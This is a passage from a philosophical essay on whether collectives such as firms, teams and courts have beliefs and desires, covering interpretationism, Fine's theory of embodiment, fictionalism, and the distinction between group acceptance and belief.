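An example of the author's own shows the difficulty. Suppose that on one structure the taxi firm's only relevant action was buying the pricing software, and everything since has been machinery running. Buying it was reasonable, so one action out of one fits, which beats 18 out of 20 if we compare proportions. If we instead compare the number of reasonable actions, we should divide each evening into as many decisions as possible. Counting a separate decision for each of an evening's 300 minutes would turn 18 reasonable choices into 5,400. But none of these ways of counting changes how rational the firm is.

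We could try to measure how much the mistakes cost. On the figures above, keeping normal prices after a signal cost the firm £275 in expected income, and raising them without one cost it £175. But the unit of utility is arbitrary. An interpretation under another structure could assign the same mistakes utility losses of 2.75 and 1.75, and nothing would show whether they were now less serious.

The stage-based interpretations that Williams uses to compare Blanca with Mona are a partial answer. They let us compare the attitudes that two interpretations assign, but they do not give us a common set of evidence and actions for judging how rational those attitudes are.

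A more promising approach would compare the structures by how well each one, together with its best beliefs and desires, predicts the same physical record, such as the prices on the firm's website and the movements of its drivers, with a penalty for complexity. Rationality would then be one part of a good explanation rather than the quantity to maximise. This fits Brouwer and colleagues' initial idea that an interpretation is a theory.

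### Collectives that are one of a kind

Lewis's later method limits the possible structures in another way, by interpreting the kind before the individual. Suppose our taxi firm is one of 50 branches with the same equipment, and an electrician wired its sensor backwards, so that it sends a signal only in dry weather. Considered alone, the branch seems to raise its prices in dry weather on purpose. The other 49 branches raise theirs in the rain because the same signal reaches the same software. If we interpret all 50 together, we can say that this branch keeps mistaking dry weather for rain.

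A firm with a unique organisation has no other branches to compare it with. Lewis wrote that if Karl were a unique being, it would be right to interpret him by himself. If we interpret the firm by itself, we can still consider its past and how it would behave in other circumstances. But if the sensor has been wired backwards since the first day, the firm's past will not reveal a mistake. Williams's first layer has a related difficulty, because a unique firm that did not copy its organisation from anywhere has no history of selection to give its parts their functions. The electrician's instructions might show what the sensor was for, but then the firm's mistake depends on what the system's designers intended.

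If a firm is not unique, choosing a kind for it is as much of a problem as it was for Karl. A signal that normally indicates rain among taxi firms may normally indicate something else among users of the same software. Appealing to what is typical also raises a more general problem. *Of Mice and Madmen* argues that Lewis's definitions make an individual's mental states depend mainly on what is statistically normal in a population, although particular individuals could swap states without changing what is normal. The paper does not treat this as a reason to reject Lewis's functionalism. But collectives often belong to small and varied populations, so what is normal is a less reliable guide to their attitudes than to Karl's.

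## What belongs to a collective and how it survives change

The rain sensor helps determine what the taxi firm believes, but it need not be part of the firm. The firm could have the same beliefs if the sensor belonged to the garage next door and the garage let the firm use its signal. Brouwer and colleagues therefore separate the question of which physical states an interpreter should use from the question of what a collective consists of. The second question becomes important when a collective changes, because an interpreter can use what a company did last year to work out what it wants now only if it is still the same company.

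### People and machines at an airport

Airport security is a plausible candidate for a single agent, though nobody would treat everyone and everything in the airport as one. It is a hybrid collective because it includes both guards, who patrol the hallways and search passengers, and devices such as cameras, luggage scanners and metal detectors. Not everything it owns affects its attitudes. The guards' coffee machine presumably doesn't, but a metal detector does, because it supplies information that a guard acts on. A camera can do more, because its software may classify a shape as dangerous and raise the alarm itself.

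According to the extended mind hypothesis, a person's mind can include things outside her body, such as a notebook she relies on in place of memory. These machines could be described in the same way. The metal detector would be part of the mind of the guard who operates it, and a camera might be part of several guards' minds at once. This description is attractive because people's attitudes could still explain what airport security believes. It suits a guard who spends all day reading a scanner's screen.

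But it requires every machine to contribute through some person. If a camera spots a weapon at night and locks a door before any guard has looked at a screen, it is hard to say whose mind the camera has extended. If a robot patrols a corridor and decides whom to stop, we would have to count it as an extension of a nearby guard, though we would never say that about a human colleague with the same job. Brouwer and colleagues see no good reason to treat the robot differently. They prefer to say that the machines extend the mind of the whole collective, so that guards and cameras can contribute to its attitudes on the same level. They accept that particular devices may extend one person's mind, and reject this only as a general account.

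Brouwer and colleagues argue that the Starbucks that has attitudes includes cafés and refrigerators as well as employees. An objector could instead distinguish two entities called Starbucks, one made up only of employees, which has beliefs, and another that also includes cafés and refrigerators, which does not. They reply that we cite Starbucks's fast staff and its good coffee machines together when we explain its success, and that positing one entity with both kinds of part explains more than positing two.

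The philosopher Kit Fine gives a more general reason not to posit extra entities in this way. In *The Identity of Social Groups* (2020), he says he thinks "France" names the same thing when we say that we visited it and when we say that it belongs to the United Nations, rather than a piece of land in the first case and a political body in the second. A house is red if its exterior is red, but "the house" still means the whole house. Similarly, a country can have land and a state as parts, and different parts can determine different properties of the whole. Starbucks could then have a belief because of its software and a pleasant smell because of its cafés.

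### Replacing the staff with software

Brouwer and colleagues imagine that Starbucks believes the time is right to expand into Namibia, and believes this simply because the head of the relevant division does. The company then develops planning software that gives the same verdicts she and her colleagues would have given, and adopts a policy of following it. Starbucks still has the belief, but now has it because of the software. The company then replaces its other staff with programs, robotic arms and self-driving vehicles, and keeps working as before at each step. In the end it has no human parts, but there seems to be no reason to stop ascribing the same attitudes to it.

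The story depends on what "working as it did before" means. If only the company's outward behaviour has to stay the same, the last replacement could be an enormous look-up table like Block's. Anyone who denies that Block's machine thinks should then deny that this company has beliefs. Brouwer and colleagues say that the company keeps its overall functional profile, which is a stronger condition if it covers how the parts work together.

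Another doubt is whether the result is still a collective or just a complicated robot. Their test is that an agent is a collective agent if its agency arises from a system of interacting elements, at least some of which are themselves agents. The elements must also help to explain the agency of the whole by being agents. So we need to know more about how the story ends:

- **One planner:** A single program makes every decision, and the arms and vehicles carry out its instructions. Nothing inside the company pursues aims of its own that help to explain what the company does. It is an agent, but not a collective one.
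- **Several planners:** One program buys coffee and tries to keep costs down, while another opens cafés and tries to increase sales. They negotiate over the budget, and the company goes into Namibia because the second program offers to delay a project elsewhere. We have to mention what each program wanted in order to explain the decision, so this is a collective agent without any people.

Thermostats may be agents on the undemanding definition of agency, so without the condition about explanation, the ones in the first company's refrigerators would make it a collective. The condition rules them out because a thermostat's one desire has nothing to do with the plan for Namibia. The test is less clear for the planner's own components. If an engineer finds it useful to say that one subroutine "wants" short delivery routes, whether the company is a collective may be a matter of degree.

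### Roles, members and arrangements

Brouwer and colleagues use Fine's theory of embodiment to describe how a collective can change. Alice is a player on the bowling team, the Sunday Afternoon Champions. On Fine's theory, there is a further object besides Alice, called Alice qua player, or Alice in her role as a player. Alice is the basis of this object and the role is its gloss, and the object exists exactly when Alice exists and has the role. Her fitness and training determine how well she bowls, but her points count towards the team's total because she is a member. The gloss also determines which facts about her matter to the team.

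The airline's evidence includes what Karl believes in his role as a buyer of aeroplanes, but not his views on cereal. An interpreter still has to discover what that role includes.

A rigid embodiment consists of particular things standing in a particular relation, R. Fine writes it as *a, b, c, … /R*. A ham sandwich, for example, is two slices of bread and a slice of ham with the ham in between. Replacing a slice or putting the ham on top gives a different rigid embodiment. A difference in R would explain how the dress code committee and the phone committee can be distinct even when they have the same members at the same time.

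A variable embodiment can change its parts. Fine writes it as */F/*, where F is a principle that picks out a thing at each time, often a rigid embodiment. The things it picks out are the manifestations of the variable embodiment. The team's history might look like this:

| Period | Who or what F picks out | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | Alice, Bob, Charlie, Delilah, Eve | R: three players, a captain (Delilah) and a manager (Eve) |
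| April to June | Alice, Bob, Carl, Delilah, Eve | R, with Carl in Charlie's place |
| From July | The same five and a computer program | R′: the program announces results, which used to be Delilah's job |

The team's score for the year includes Charlie's points up to March and Carl's from April. Any points Carl scored bowling for a rival in February do not count. The last row shows that R can change too. Fine argues for this against the philosopher Katherine Ritchie's earlier view that a group lasts only as long as its structure does. Companies absorb other companies and shed divisions, and a country can survive a revolution that replaces its whole system of government.

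### Which principle is the right one

Another principle, F′, picks out the same team until March and nothing afterwards. If F′ is the right principle, the team ceased to exist when Charlie left. Saying that F is right because the team survived only restates the claim. Brouwer and colleagues point out that Fine does not explain how to choose between such principles.

They propose that the ideal interpreter should choose the principle whose stages, taken together, make the collective most rational over time. Suppose the team paid a deposit in March for a tournament in June, and Carl and the others then turned up and played. On F, the team paid the deposit to play in the tournament, and then played. On F′, one team paid for a tournament it never entered, and another arrived expecting to use a booking it had not made. F makes much better sense of what happened.

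This is like a psychological-continuity view of personal identity, on which Blanca is the person who lived in her flat ten years ago if enough of that person's memories, beliefs and intentions have carried over to her. Replacing members does not matter much on such a view, as long as the collective keeps acting on what it has learned and planned. Fine says instead that a group's unity comes largely from its members' shared thought that this is *our* association or *our* nation. A company run by several programs could count as unified on the first account but not on Fine's, if the programs carried out long plans together without any of them having a thought about the company.

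Taken literally, the proposal would also favour some odd principles. Suppose the team once bet all its savings on a horse with almost no chance of winning. A principle that picks out the team on every day except that one gives it a more rational history. But this principle needs a special exception, and it leaves no one who could have spent the team's money. As with the taxi firm's evidence, maximising rationality is not enough.

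### A merger, a split and a change of aims

Suppose a large bakery firm, North, saves for years to buy a smaller rival, South, which fights the takeover and loses. A principle that identifies the combined firm with North makes North's saving look sensible. A principle that identifies it with South implies that South resisted the takeover and then eagerly closed its own shops. The first principle makes the firm's behaviour more rational, which favours saying that North survived and absorbed South.

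If North and South merge as equals after a year of joint planning, it makes as much sense to treat the new firm as a continuation of North as of South. Under Fine's rule, two variable embodiments are the same only if their principles pick out the same thing at every time. The principle that traces North into the new firm and the one that traces South pick out different things before the merger, so they define two firms that now share one staff and one bank account. We could avoid that strange result by saying that both firms ended and a third began, but their plans for the merger give us no reason to. A merger agreement might settle the question by naming the firm that survives.

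Suppose that North divides into two firms, each with half the staff and a copy of all the records, and each carries on with the old plans. Again, two principles are equally good, one identifying North with the first successor and the other with the second. The same problem arises for persons in the thought experiment where surgeons put each half of someone's brain into a different body. Rationality does rule out the answer that North continues as a single firm in two halves. If both successors want the same warehouse and bid its price up from £400,000 to £500,000, that single firm has wasted £100,000 by bidding against itself.

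The hardest case is a firm that abruptly reverses its aims. Suppose a coal company sells its mines one morning and starts to campaign against coal. If it has just learned that coal is no longer profitable, it may still want money and have changed only its beliefs. But suppose it has learned nothing, and has changed course only because a new owner dislikes coal. Updating on evidence changes an agent's credences but gives it no reason to change its basic desires, and no single set of basic desires makes good sense of the company's behaviour both before and after that morning. The interpreter could therefore say that the old company ended and a new one began, since each would be more rational than a single company that survived the change.

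This seems wrong, since we would normally say that the company had changed course. Brouwer and colleagues themselves want to be able to say that ethical values matter more to a company now than they used to. Also, if a new company began that morning, it would start with detailed beliefs about thousands of customers without ever having had any evidence about them. The principle that implies the company survived explains these beliefs, while the principle that implies it ended explains the new aims. Unless the proposal includes a way to weigh the two principles, it may be indeterminate whether the company survived.

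An abrupt change of structure is easier to deal with. Fine imagines a society, the Inconstants, whose policy is to reorganise itself radically every year. An interpreter can attribute each upheaval to one lasting aim, so the Inconstants remain the same society even though almost none of their organisation survives.

### What convention settles

An interpreter who has found a collective's cognitive structure could use it to draw the collective's boundaries. The parliamentarian would then belong to the transportation board, and the lawyer on retainer to the company. Brouwer and colleagues describe this option but do not insist on it. Collectives are human artefacts, and people may be entitled to decide who belongs to them. On that view, the interpreter would look up the membership rules and accept that some of what determines a collective's attitudes lies outside it. The law firm with many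 clients is a reason to prefer this second option.

The second option need not make membership arbitrary. Parliaments share membership rules with one another, as do football teams, and the law limits what rules an organisation can adopt. Informal groups such as circles of friends may have natural default rules that nobody laid down. *What are social groups?* goes further, arguing that groups are too diverse for any single account or simple typology. It proposes to describe each kind separately, including how its groups are built and what sets up the conditions for them.

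Convention can also affect how long a collective lasts. Brouwer and colleagues say that many variations in F would make no difference to how rational the collective was, so the interpreter narrows the choice without fully settling it. But convention and rationality may conflict. In Fine's example, no committee in a university department lasts more than a year under the rules without the department's consent. Suppose nobody remembers to ask, and the grievance committee keeps hearing complaints sensibly for another six months. By the rules it no longer exists, but the most rational history continues. We could say that the official committee ended while an unofficial agent carried on, but that would again separate the institution from the agent.

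The example also raises a problem of circularity. The department has to consent to *this* committee's continuing, so we seem to need to know which committee it is before we can say what its continued existence consists in. Fine suggests the circle may be harmless, because the committee enters the account only as something people are thinking about.

### Objections to Fine's theory

According to Fine's existence principle, whenever some things exist and stand in a relation, there is a rigid embodiment of those things in that relation. So if Alice, Bob and a stranger in Peru were all born on a Tuesday, there is an object that consists of the three of them being born on the same day of the week. Brouwer and colleagues worry that the principle would produce far too many collectives, and note that Gabriel Uzquiano has criticised it. In *Groups* (2018), Uzquiano holds instead that a group at a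 given time is nothing over and above some individuals who meet a complex condition. For example, a queue is just some people in a certain spatial arrangement.

Brouwer and colleagues say they do not need the principle in its general form. They can ignore the Tuesday trio, because it does nothing that beliefs and desires are needed to explain. The bowling team without its manager, Eve, is harder to ignore. This smaller group also enters tournaments and tries to win them, so an interpreter might find a second agent with almost the same attitudes. Membership rules would help here, since Eve is on the team under those rules.

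Fine's theory also seems to have trouble with groups that have no members. A variable embodiment exists only when it has a manifestation, but the United States Supreme Court would apparently survive if all the justices resigned at once. In *There Are no Empty Groups*, Strohmaier (2019) replies by comparing the Court to the presidency. If a president dies and nobody has yet taken over, the office still exists with all its powers, but there is no president. Likewise, he says, the type Supreme Court would still exist, but no actual group would belong to it. He admits that this sounds less natural for a corporation that has no physical parts but still owns patents. On his view, we should say only that the corporation would own them if it existed.

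For beliefs and desires, Strohmaier's answer fits interpretationism well, because an empty court gathers no evidence and decides nothing. The arrival of new justices is a less clear case. A new president is a different person, but most people would say that the same Court had resumed its work. Fine's theory seems to allow this, since F could pick out something before the gap and something after it.

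*De‐Fining Material Things* (2019) objects that Fine's two operations leave out wholes with both permanent and replaceable immediate parts. A rigid embodiment has all its immediate parts timelessly, and a variable embodiment has only temporary material parts. A band that changes drummers every year but could not survive losing its singer seems to have both kinds of part. One could reply that F picks out only arrangements that include the singer. She would then be in the band for as long as it existed, but on Fine's theory she would still be only a temporary part of it, like the drummers.

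## Whether interpretable collectives really have beliefs and goals

Suppose an interpreter has settled which people and machines belong to Starbucks and found the beliefs and desires that make best sense of it. An interpretationist will say that Starbucks really has those beliefs and desires. Many philosophers disagree. Some think that talk about a company's beliefs is only a convenient way of talking about people, and others think companies lack something every believer needs.

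### Predicting a company as one predicts a person

Dennett distinguishes three ways to predict what something will do. We can take the physical stance and apply the laws of physics. We can take the design stance and assume that it will do what its maker designed it to do, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the time we set. Or we can take the intentional stance, where we treat it as a rational agent, work out which beliefs and desires it ought to have in its situation, and predict that it will act on them. Dennett holds that anything whose behaviour we can reliably predict from the intentional stance has beliefs and desires.

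Interpretationism seems to imply that too many things have beliefs and desires. We could predict that a lectern will stay still by supposing that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. Dennett replies that we already knew the lectern would not move. The intentional stance has to let us predict things that we could not have predicted without it.

The philosopher Deborah Tollefsen extended this view to groups in her dissertation, *Interpreting Organizations* (2002), and in later work. Her argument runs roughly like this:

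1. If we can consistently and usefully interpret a system's behaviour from the intentional stance, the system is an intentional agent.
2. We can interpret the behaviour of some organisations in this way.
3. So some organisations are intentional agents.

Tollefsen (2002), in *Organizations as true believers*, supports the second premise with the example of Ford. The company wants to avoid losing money on its large vehicles and believes that people are less likely to buy them when fuel is expensive. So if fuel prices rise, we can predict that Ford will offer discounts on them. *Interpreting Organizations* adds that an agent needs a rational point of view from which to deliberate, which makes it a locus of authority and responsibility. Organisations have one, on her account, whereas a stampede presumably does not.

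One could object that when we predict what Ford will do, we may only be predicting the executives who set its prices. Similarly, if you drive behind a car, you can predict that it will stop at red lights and speed up on an empty road, but you do not conclude that the car has beliefs about the lights, because you are predicting the driver. And once we know what the executives believe and want, ascribing attitudes to Ford as well seems to tell us nothing new, which was also the problem with ascribing them to the lectern.

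The objection that we learn nothing new by ascribing beliefs to collectives would apply equally to individual people. Someone who knew enough physics could predict Blanca's movements without ascribing any beliefs to her. Dennett answers that such a person would miss a real pattern. Walking, cycling and taking a taxi to the café have in common that each would get Blanca some coffee. Similarly, cutting prices, offering cheaper loans and paying dealers a bonus could each help Ford sell more cars.

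The comparison with the driver is harder to dismiss. If a new driver takes over the car, it will probably go somewhere else. Some companies run by a founder are like this, and change course whenever he changes his mind. Others keep the same strategy through several changes of management, because budgets, contracts and routines hold each new manager to it. That pattern is hard to attribute to any particular executives, so Tollefsen's argument is stronger for these companies.

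Lars Moen challenges the claim that ascribing agency to groups helps us predict and explain what they do. He thinks List and Pettit, in particular, do not fully appreciate what happens when members act strategically. For example, a judge who wants the court to clear a defendant might vote that there was no valid contract, although he thinks there was one. Someone who relied on the court's past judgments about contracts could then predict the wrong verdict. The problem is probably worst in small committees, where one vote can change the result. An ideal interpreter can allow for strategic voting because she knows what the judges want, but in such cases the judges' attitudes explain more than the court's do.

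### Whether anyone has to do the interpreting

Lewis uses the interpreter only to dramatise the problem, so no actual person's opinion helps determine what Karl believes. But Tollefsen's first premise mentions usefulness, which depends on who is using the interpretation. An investor and a safety inspector may find different interpretations of Ford useful.

Williams makes a similar complaint about Dennett. If Blanca's beliefs depended on an interpreter's projects and opinions, claims about them would be true only relative to that interpreter, and the interpreter's own attitudes would depend on someone else's in the same way. *Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter* agrees that interpretation should not depend on the interpreter's particular interests. If a lion's interests differ from ours, the correct interpretation of the lion has to suit its interests. Interpretation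 also should not depend on what an ordinary interpreter could notice. We can interpret bees as seeing ultraviolet colours, for example, but we need a theory of optics to do so.

The paper does allow for more abstract interests, following a suggestion by the philosopher John Hawthorne. Anyone who is interested in whether it is raining is also interested in whether it is true that it is raining. So every agent has some interest in truth, and an interpreter can look for conditions under which beliefs are true without favouring anybody's particular concerns. But this requires the interpreter to start with the notion of truth, which does not belong to physics, and Lewis wanted to start from physical facts alone.

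Tollefsen can avoid most of this trouble, because in her dissertation she requires only that an agent be interpretable. A company that nobody has ever thought about can meet that condition. On this reading, she and Lewis agree that actual interpreters are unnecessary, though "usefully" still has to be defined without mentioning anyone's purposes.

In her more recent *Shaping the Institutional Mind*, Tollefsen (2025) gives actual interpreters a different role. She adopts the philosopher Victoria McGeer's view that we ascribe attitudes partly to regulate one another. If you tell a friend you intend to join him at the gym, he will expect you there and may ask for an explanation if you don't come. This makes you more likely to go, so the ascription helps to make itself true. Tollefsen thinks we also regulate institutions by ascribing attitudes to them.

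Her main example is a criminal case against the Bank of New England. As she describes it, three tellers cashed separate cheques for one customer. Each cheque was for less than $10,000, but the total was more, and the bank failed to report the transfer as the law required. The tellers' supervisor knew about the law but not about the cheques. No employee knew enough to be guilty, but the court convicted the bank on the ground that it had the collective knowledge of its employees. Most banks now use software to track deposits and identify those they have to report.

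Suppose the cheques were for $4,000 each. The court in effect credited the bank with knowing that they came to $12,000, though nobody had added them up. An ideal interpreter would probably disagree, because nothing the bank did at the time depended on the total. Once software adds up the cheques and a total above $10,000 triggers a report, an interpreter has reason to assign the bank a belief about the total. The court's ascription helped to bring this about only by causing banks to change. It did not make it true that the bank had already known the total, and Tollefsen herself says that the court was not detecting an existing mental state.

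Companies also try to regulate themselves in this way. In 1999 the tobacco firm Philip Morris began presenting itself to employees and the public as a responsible company that made a dangerous product. A story like this creates expectations about what the company will do next, even if the company tells it for selfish reasons.

Tollefsen still thinks interpretivism supports the reality of group agents, but she says the regulative view can remain agnostic about whether they are real. Perhaps the ascriptions regulate only individual employees, who then produce the behaviour we expect of the company. This possibility does not count against group agents, though. Blanca's beliefs would still be hers even if other people's expectations had made her more consistent.

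### What has to happen inside

Tollefsen and the followers of Lewis disagree more clearly about what grounds the attitudes. In her view, a group's attitudes are dispositions of the whole group. She allows that scientists may find the mechanisms behind these dispositions, but the mechanisms need not take any particular form. In *Groups as Agents*, a review of Tollefsen's 2015 book, Ritchie describes Tollefsen's approach as based on how we interpret groups. Brouwer and colleagues also ask which physical states constitute each attitude. For the electricity company, their answer is the state of its accounts system.

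Suppose a complaints office works like Block's machine. Its clerks look up each customer's history in an enormous manual and copy out the listed reply. If the office's attitudes are just its dispositions, it has the same attitudes as an office whose staff discuss each case and keep track of what they have promised. Anyone who denies that Block's machine thinks should reject this conclusion.

Bryce Huebner defends the idea of collective minds but requires more than successful prediction of a group's behaviour. On his view, a group has mental states of its own only if it has specialised parts that process different information and pass representations to one another. He warns against ascribing a mind to a group whose behaviour merely carries out the plans of a few powerful people, such as a company that does whatever its founder wants. He also warns against ascribing one to a group whose behaviour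 emerges from simple rules that each individual follows, such as a flock of birds that turns in unison because each bird copies its neighbours.

The manual would presumably fail Huebner's test too, because the clerks pass on no information about the customer that any other part of the office could use. The taxi firm does a little better, because its pricing program and its driver program use the sensor's signal in different ways. Even so, it has at most a very simple mind. Neither Huebner's demand nor Williams's appeal to internal organisation specifies how much structure is enough.

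Corver (2025), in *Explaining collective agency*, also objects to treating a collective as a black box. He argues that the primary evidence for a collective's attitudes should be the attitudes of the members who take part in its internal processes. He seems right that we should look inside, and an ideal interpreter, who knows every relevant lower-level fact, has already done so. But while the judges in a court have opinions about the case, the electricity company keeps its customers' balances in a database. We can learn from the employees' attitudes that they rely on the database, but not what balance it records for a customer, so members' attitudes are a poor choice of primary evidence for such a company's attitudes.

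### Group agents as fictions

In 1975 Anthony Quinton wrote that ascribing beliefs to groups is "plainly metaphorical" and always an indirect way of ascribing them to members. On his view, saying that the industrial working class is determined to resist laws against trade unions means that all or most industrial workers are determined to resist them.

These are two claims, and they do not fit together well. If the sentence about the working class is an indirect way of describing workers, it is literally true when most workers are determined to resist. It is then no more metaphorical than the claim that the average family has 1.8 children.

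The indirect reading suits the working class, which has no procedures for deciding anything, but it is less plausible for organised groups. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one of Gilbert's examples, in which every member of a philosophy department believes that eating meat is immoral but keeps quiet for fear of how colleagues and students would react. We would not normally say that the department believes it. An interpreter can explain this by pointing out that the members' opinions never affect what the department teaches, buys or votes for, so ascribing the belief to the department would explain nothing.

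Tollefsen points out that if ascriptions of beliefs and goals to collectives are only metaphorical, and so always false, it becomes more puzzling that lawyers, reporters and social scientists find them so useful. Her regulative view suggests one explanation, since a false ascription can still change how people behave. This weakens the argument against fictionalism.

Pettit (2014), in *Group Agents are Not Expressive, Pragmatic or Theoretical Fictions*, distinguishes three versions of the view that group agents are fictions and rejects all of them. On the expressive version, ascriptions of agency to groups are metaphors. One reason to doubt this is that we hold groups to what they have said, whereas we don't expect a metaphor about a nervous stock market to be consistent with earlier ones. If a court contradicts an earlier ruling, for example, people demand an explanation, and the court may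 have to overturn one of the two.

On the pragmatic version, the agency really belongs to a particular individual or set of individuals, and we ascribe it to the group for convenience. Thomas Hobbes held a view like this. He thought that a multitude becomes one person when its members authorise a representative to speak for them. This works well if the representative is a monarch, but the voting case shows that the group may contradict itself if a majority speaks for it. Members can prevent this by letting the group reach some conclusions that most of them reject, but then the group is not merely expressing conclusions that a majority already held.

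The theoretical version is that we could explain the social world just as well without group agents. Pettit's work with List suggests the reply that we would miss patterns that persist while the members' attitudes vary, as when different votes lead to the same verdict. A critic can answer that a sufficiently detailed account of the members would include those patterns. That is probably true, but interpretationists do not need group agents to be indispensable. A complete description of atoms would explain everything about tables, but tables would still exist. Likewise, if an arrangement of people and machines meets the conditions for having a belief, the belief exists even if we could explain the social world without mentioning it.

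Raimo Tuomela tries to combine realism and fictionalism about collective attitudes. According to a review of his book *Social Ontology*, he thinks we cannot analyse collective intentions in terms of ordinary individual ones, but denies that collective attitudes exist as states that cause anything. On his view, when we take the intentional stance towards groups, we only treat them as if they had minds. This is hard to accept for someone who thinks that having an attitude consists in being correctly interpretable as having it. On that theory, if the best interpretation of a group assigns it a goal, that is enough for the goal to be real. To maintain that such goals are only "as if", Tuomela needs a more demanding theory of real attitudes.

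### Individuals and their proxies

Kirk Ludwig tries to show in detail how we can talk about group action without assuming that groups are agents. He begins with sentences such as "We sank the boat". This can mean either that each of us sank a boat or that there was a single sinking of which each of us, and nobody else, was an agent. The second reading describes something we did together but mentions only individuals as agents. If we sank the boat intentionally, each of us intended to help sink it according to a plan we shared.

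Ludwig extends this to institutions through roles. "The Supreme Court ruled against the company" is about the people who were justices at the time, and there are justices only because people accept rules that assign certain powers to whoever holds the position. The same approach explains proxy agency. When a spokesperson announces that a firm will close a factory, her words count as the firm's announcement because others have accepted an arrangement that gives her words this status. Those others also contribute to the announcement by helping to make it the firm's, though they do not cause her to speak.

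This analysis can redescribe many of the examples that seem to favour group agents. The law firm contests a claim as the company's proxy. The parliamentarian's use of the gavel starts a meeting because of the role he holds. The workers who own their firm have jointly adopted a procedure, and by following it each takes part in buying the guard, even though none of them thinks the purchase wise. These cases count against the thesis that members' attitudes alone determine a group's attitudes and actions, but not against individualism, since lawyers and parliamentarians are individuals too.

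The electricity company is a harder case for Ludwig. Ludwig could say that the people who installed the billing system charge the customer £84, just as someone who sets a mousetrap catches the mouse even if she is asleep at the time. That may be a good account of the action, but it does not identify anyone who believes that the customer owes £84. Ludwig therefore has to say that there is a record of the debt but no belief about it.

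The disagreement is about whether to call the system's record of an unpaid bill a belief. This record leads the system to send reminders, add a late fee and refuse the customer a cheaper tariff, and the system stops doing these things when the payment arrives. An interpretationist thinks that a state with such effects is a belief if the system is rational enough. An individualist can describe all these effects and still not call the record a belief.

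One reason to withhold attributions of belief is holism, the view that nothing can have a single belief by itself. Believing that a customer owes £84 seems to require beliefs about money, customers and debts. Tollefsen lists Ludwig among the philosophers who argue from holism that institutions are not intentional agents. The company as a whole is a better candidate for belief than its billing system because it has a richer set of states, including contracts, budgets and legal advice. But an interpreter should not assume that the company has Blanca's concept of debt, which involves guilt, trust and what friends owe one another. The content of the company's belief may be much coarser.

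If Starbucks replaces all its staff with several negotiating programs, Ludwig's account of what the company does depends on whether the programs are agents. If they are, his analysis can treat them as it treats people, and the company is again just several agents acting together. If they are not, he has to attribute the company's actions to people such as the shareholders who let the programs run the business. He could say that the shareholders opened the cafés in Namibia, much as someone who sets a mousetrap catches the mouse. This is less convincing if the shareholders have never heard of the plan to open the cafés and the programs have changed it many times since anyone last checked.

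### Accepting without believing

Other philosophers agree that groups have attitudes of their own but think groups accept propositions rather than believe them. To accept a proposition is to adopt it as a basis for reasoning and action, whether or not one believes it. A barrister can accept for the purposes of the trial that her client is innocent while privately doubting it. Broncano-Berrocal, in *Pluralistic Summativism about Group Belief*, distinguishes this dispute from the one over whether a group's beliefs are just summaries of its members' beliefs.

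K. Brad Wray gives four differences between the two attitudes, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports:

- We can accept what we do not believe, but cannot believe what we do not accept.
- Acceptance often results from considering one's goals.
- Belief is a disposition to feel that something is true.
- Acceptance is voluntary and belief is not.

Wray argues that the attitudes of groups are always acceptances rather than beliefs. Suppose half of a hiring committee ranks Baker first and Chen last, the other half ranks Chen first and Baker last, and everyone ranks Adams second. After hours of argument, they agree to appoint Adams. They chose the view that Adams is the best candidate in order to end the meeting with an appointment, and none of them feels that it is true. It seems more accurate to say that the committee accepted this view than that it believed it.

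Tollefsen replies that "we cannot believe at will" is an empirical claim about human beings, so it may not hold for groups. Gilbert replies that Wray assumes group belief must have every feature of individual belief. These replies show that the argument is not conclusive, but they leave open when a group does believe something. On Gilbert's own theory, a group believes a proposition if its members have jointly committed to believing it as a body. They need not believe it individually, but they must not flatly contradict it when they speak as members. By this standard, the hiring committee does believe that Adams is the best candidate.

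Interpretationists can join this dispute because, although belief and acceptance can lead to the same action, we can often tell them apart by looking at more of what someone does. If you only see someone turn left on her way to the bank, you cannot tell whether she believes that it is on the left or merely accepts this. But people accept things for particular purposes, whereas their beliefs affect everything they do. The barrister who merely accepts that her client is innocent will argue for this in court, but she might not leave him alone with her handbag.

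Similarly, suppose that a company's board resolves to treat its product as safe, and the company says so in public. It can buy insurance for £30 million that pays £100 million if the product is harmful. If the company cares only about money, and values money equally whether or not the product is harmful, the insurance is worth buying only if its credence in harm is above 0.3. If it buys the insurance and has no other reason to, an interpreter should conclude that it doesn't believe what it says. So on this view a board's vote gives the company a belief only if it changes how the company sets prices, buys insurance and plans research, and often it won't. This answers Wray's point about voluntariness without claiming that groups can believe at will.

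Jennifer Lackey uses group lies to argue against theories that let a group choose what it believes. In her example, the directors of a tobacco company all know that smoking is deadly, but they jointly agree to accept, as the company's view, that it is safe, and then announce this to the public. The company is clearly lying. But if joint acceptance were enough for group belief, the company would believe what it announced, so it would not be lying. Any company could then avoid lying by having its directors jointly accept a claim before announcing it.

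Bluffing raises the same problem. An oil company might tell reporters that the chemicals it is using to clean up a spill are harmless, without having tried to find out whether they are. The directors agreed on the statement only to protect the company's reputation. Unlike a liar, who says what she thinks is false, a bluffer of this kind does not care whether what she says is true. Yet on a theory that says the directors' agreement creates a belief, the company's statement also counts as a sincere assertion.

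This is a strong objection to Gilbert's theory, at least as an account of all group belief. It does not threaten interpretationism, because an interpreter considers everything the company does. In a real case, Stanton Glantz and his colleagues analysed thousands of pages of internal documents from the tobacco firm Brown and Williamson. They concluded that the firm had known for more than thirty years that cigarettes were addictive, and had hidden adverse scientific evidence from the government and the public. Hiding that evidence would have made no sense if the firm had not believed in the danger. For the oil company, the best interpretation may be that it has a middling credence that the chemicals are harmless and little desire to find out.

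Lackey's own account is closer to Quinton's. A group believes something if a significant percentage of its operative members, who have the authority to decide on its behalf, believe it, and if their reasons are coherent when taken together. If all the directors on a board believe that someone is stealing from the firm, but each suspects a different colleague and trusts the rest, their reasons conflict, and the second condition would rule out a group belief. Lackey's account gives the right result about the tobacco company, but it also implies that the electricity company has no belief about a balance that no employee has seen. Group lies give us no reason to accept that implication, since interpretationists can explain the lies without it.

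### Whether belief requires experience

Wray's third difference is that belief involves feeling that something is true. If so, perhaps only conscious beings have beliefs. Pautz comes close to this conclusion while remaining an interpretationist.

According to Pautz, if something red and round appears to be right in front of you, it is very hard not to believe it is there, and if you are in terrible pain, you are apt to want it to stop. He thinks these connections hold necessarily and that interpretationism can explain why. On his account, conscious experiences by their nature give us reasons, and the correct interpretation, other things being equal, assigns beliefs and desires that fit those reasons. So Sally's reasons come partly from how things consciously appear to her, whereas Williams holds that they come only from the functions of her perceptual states.

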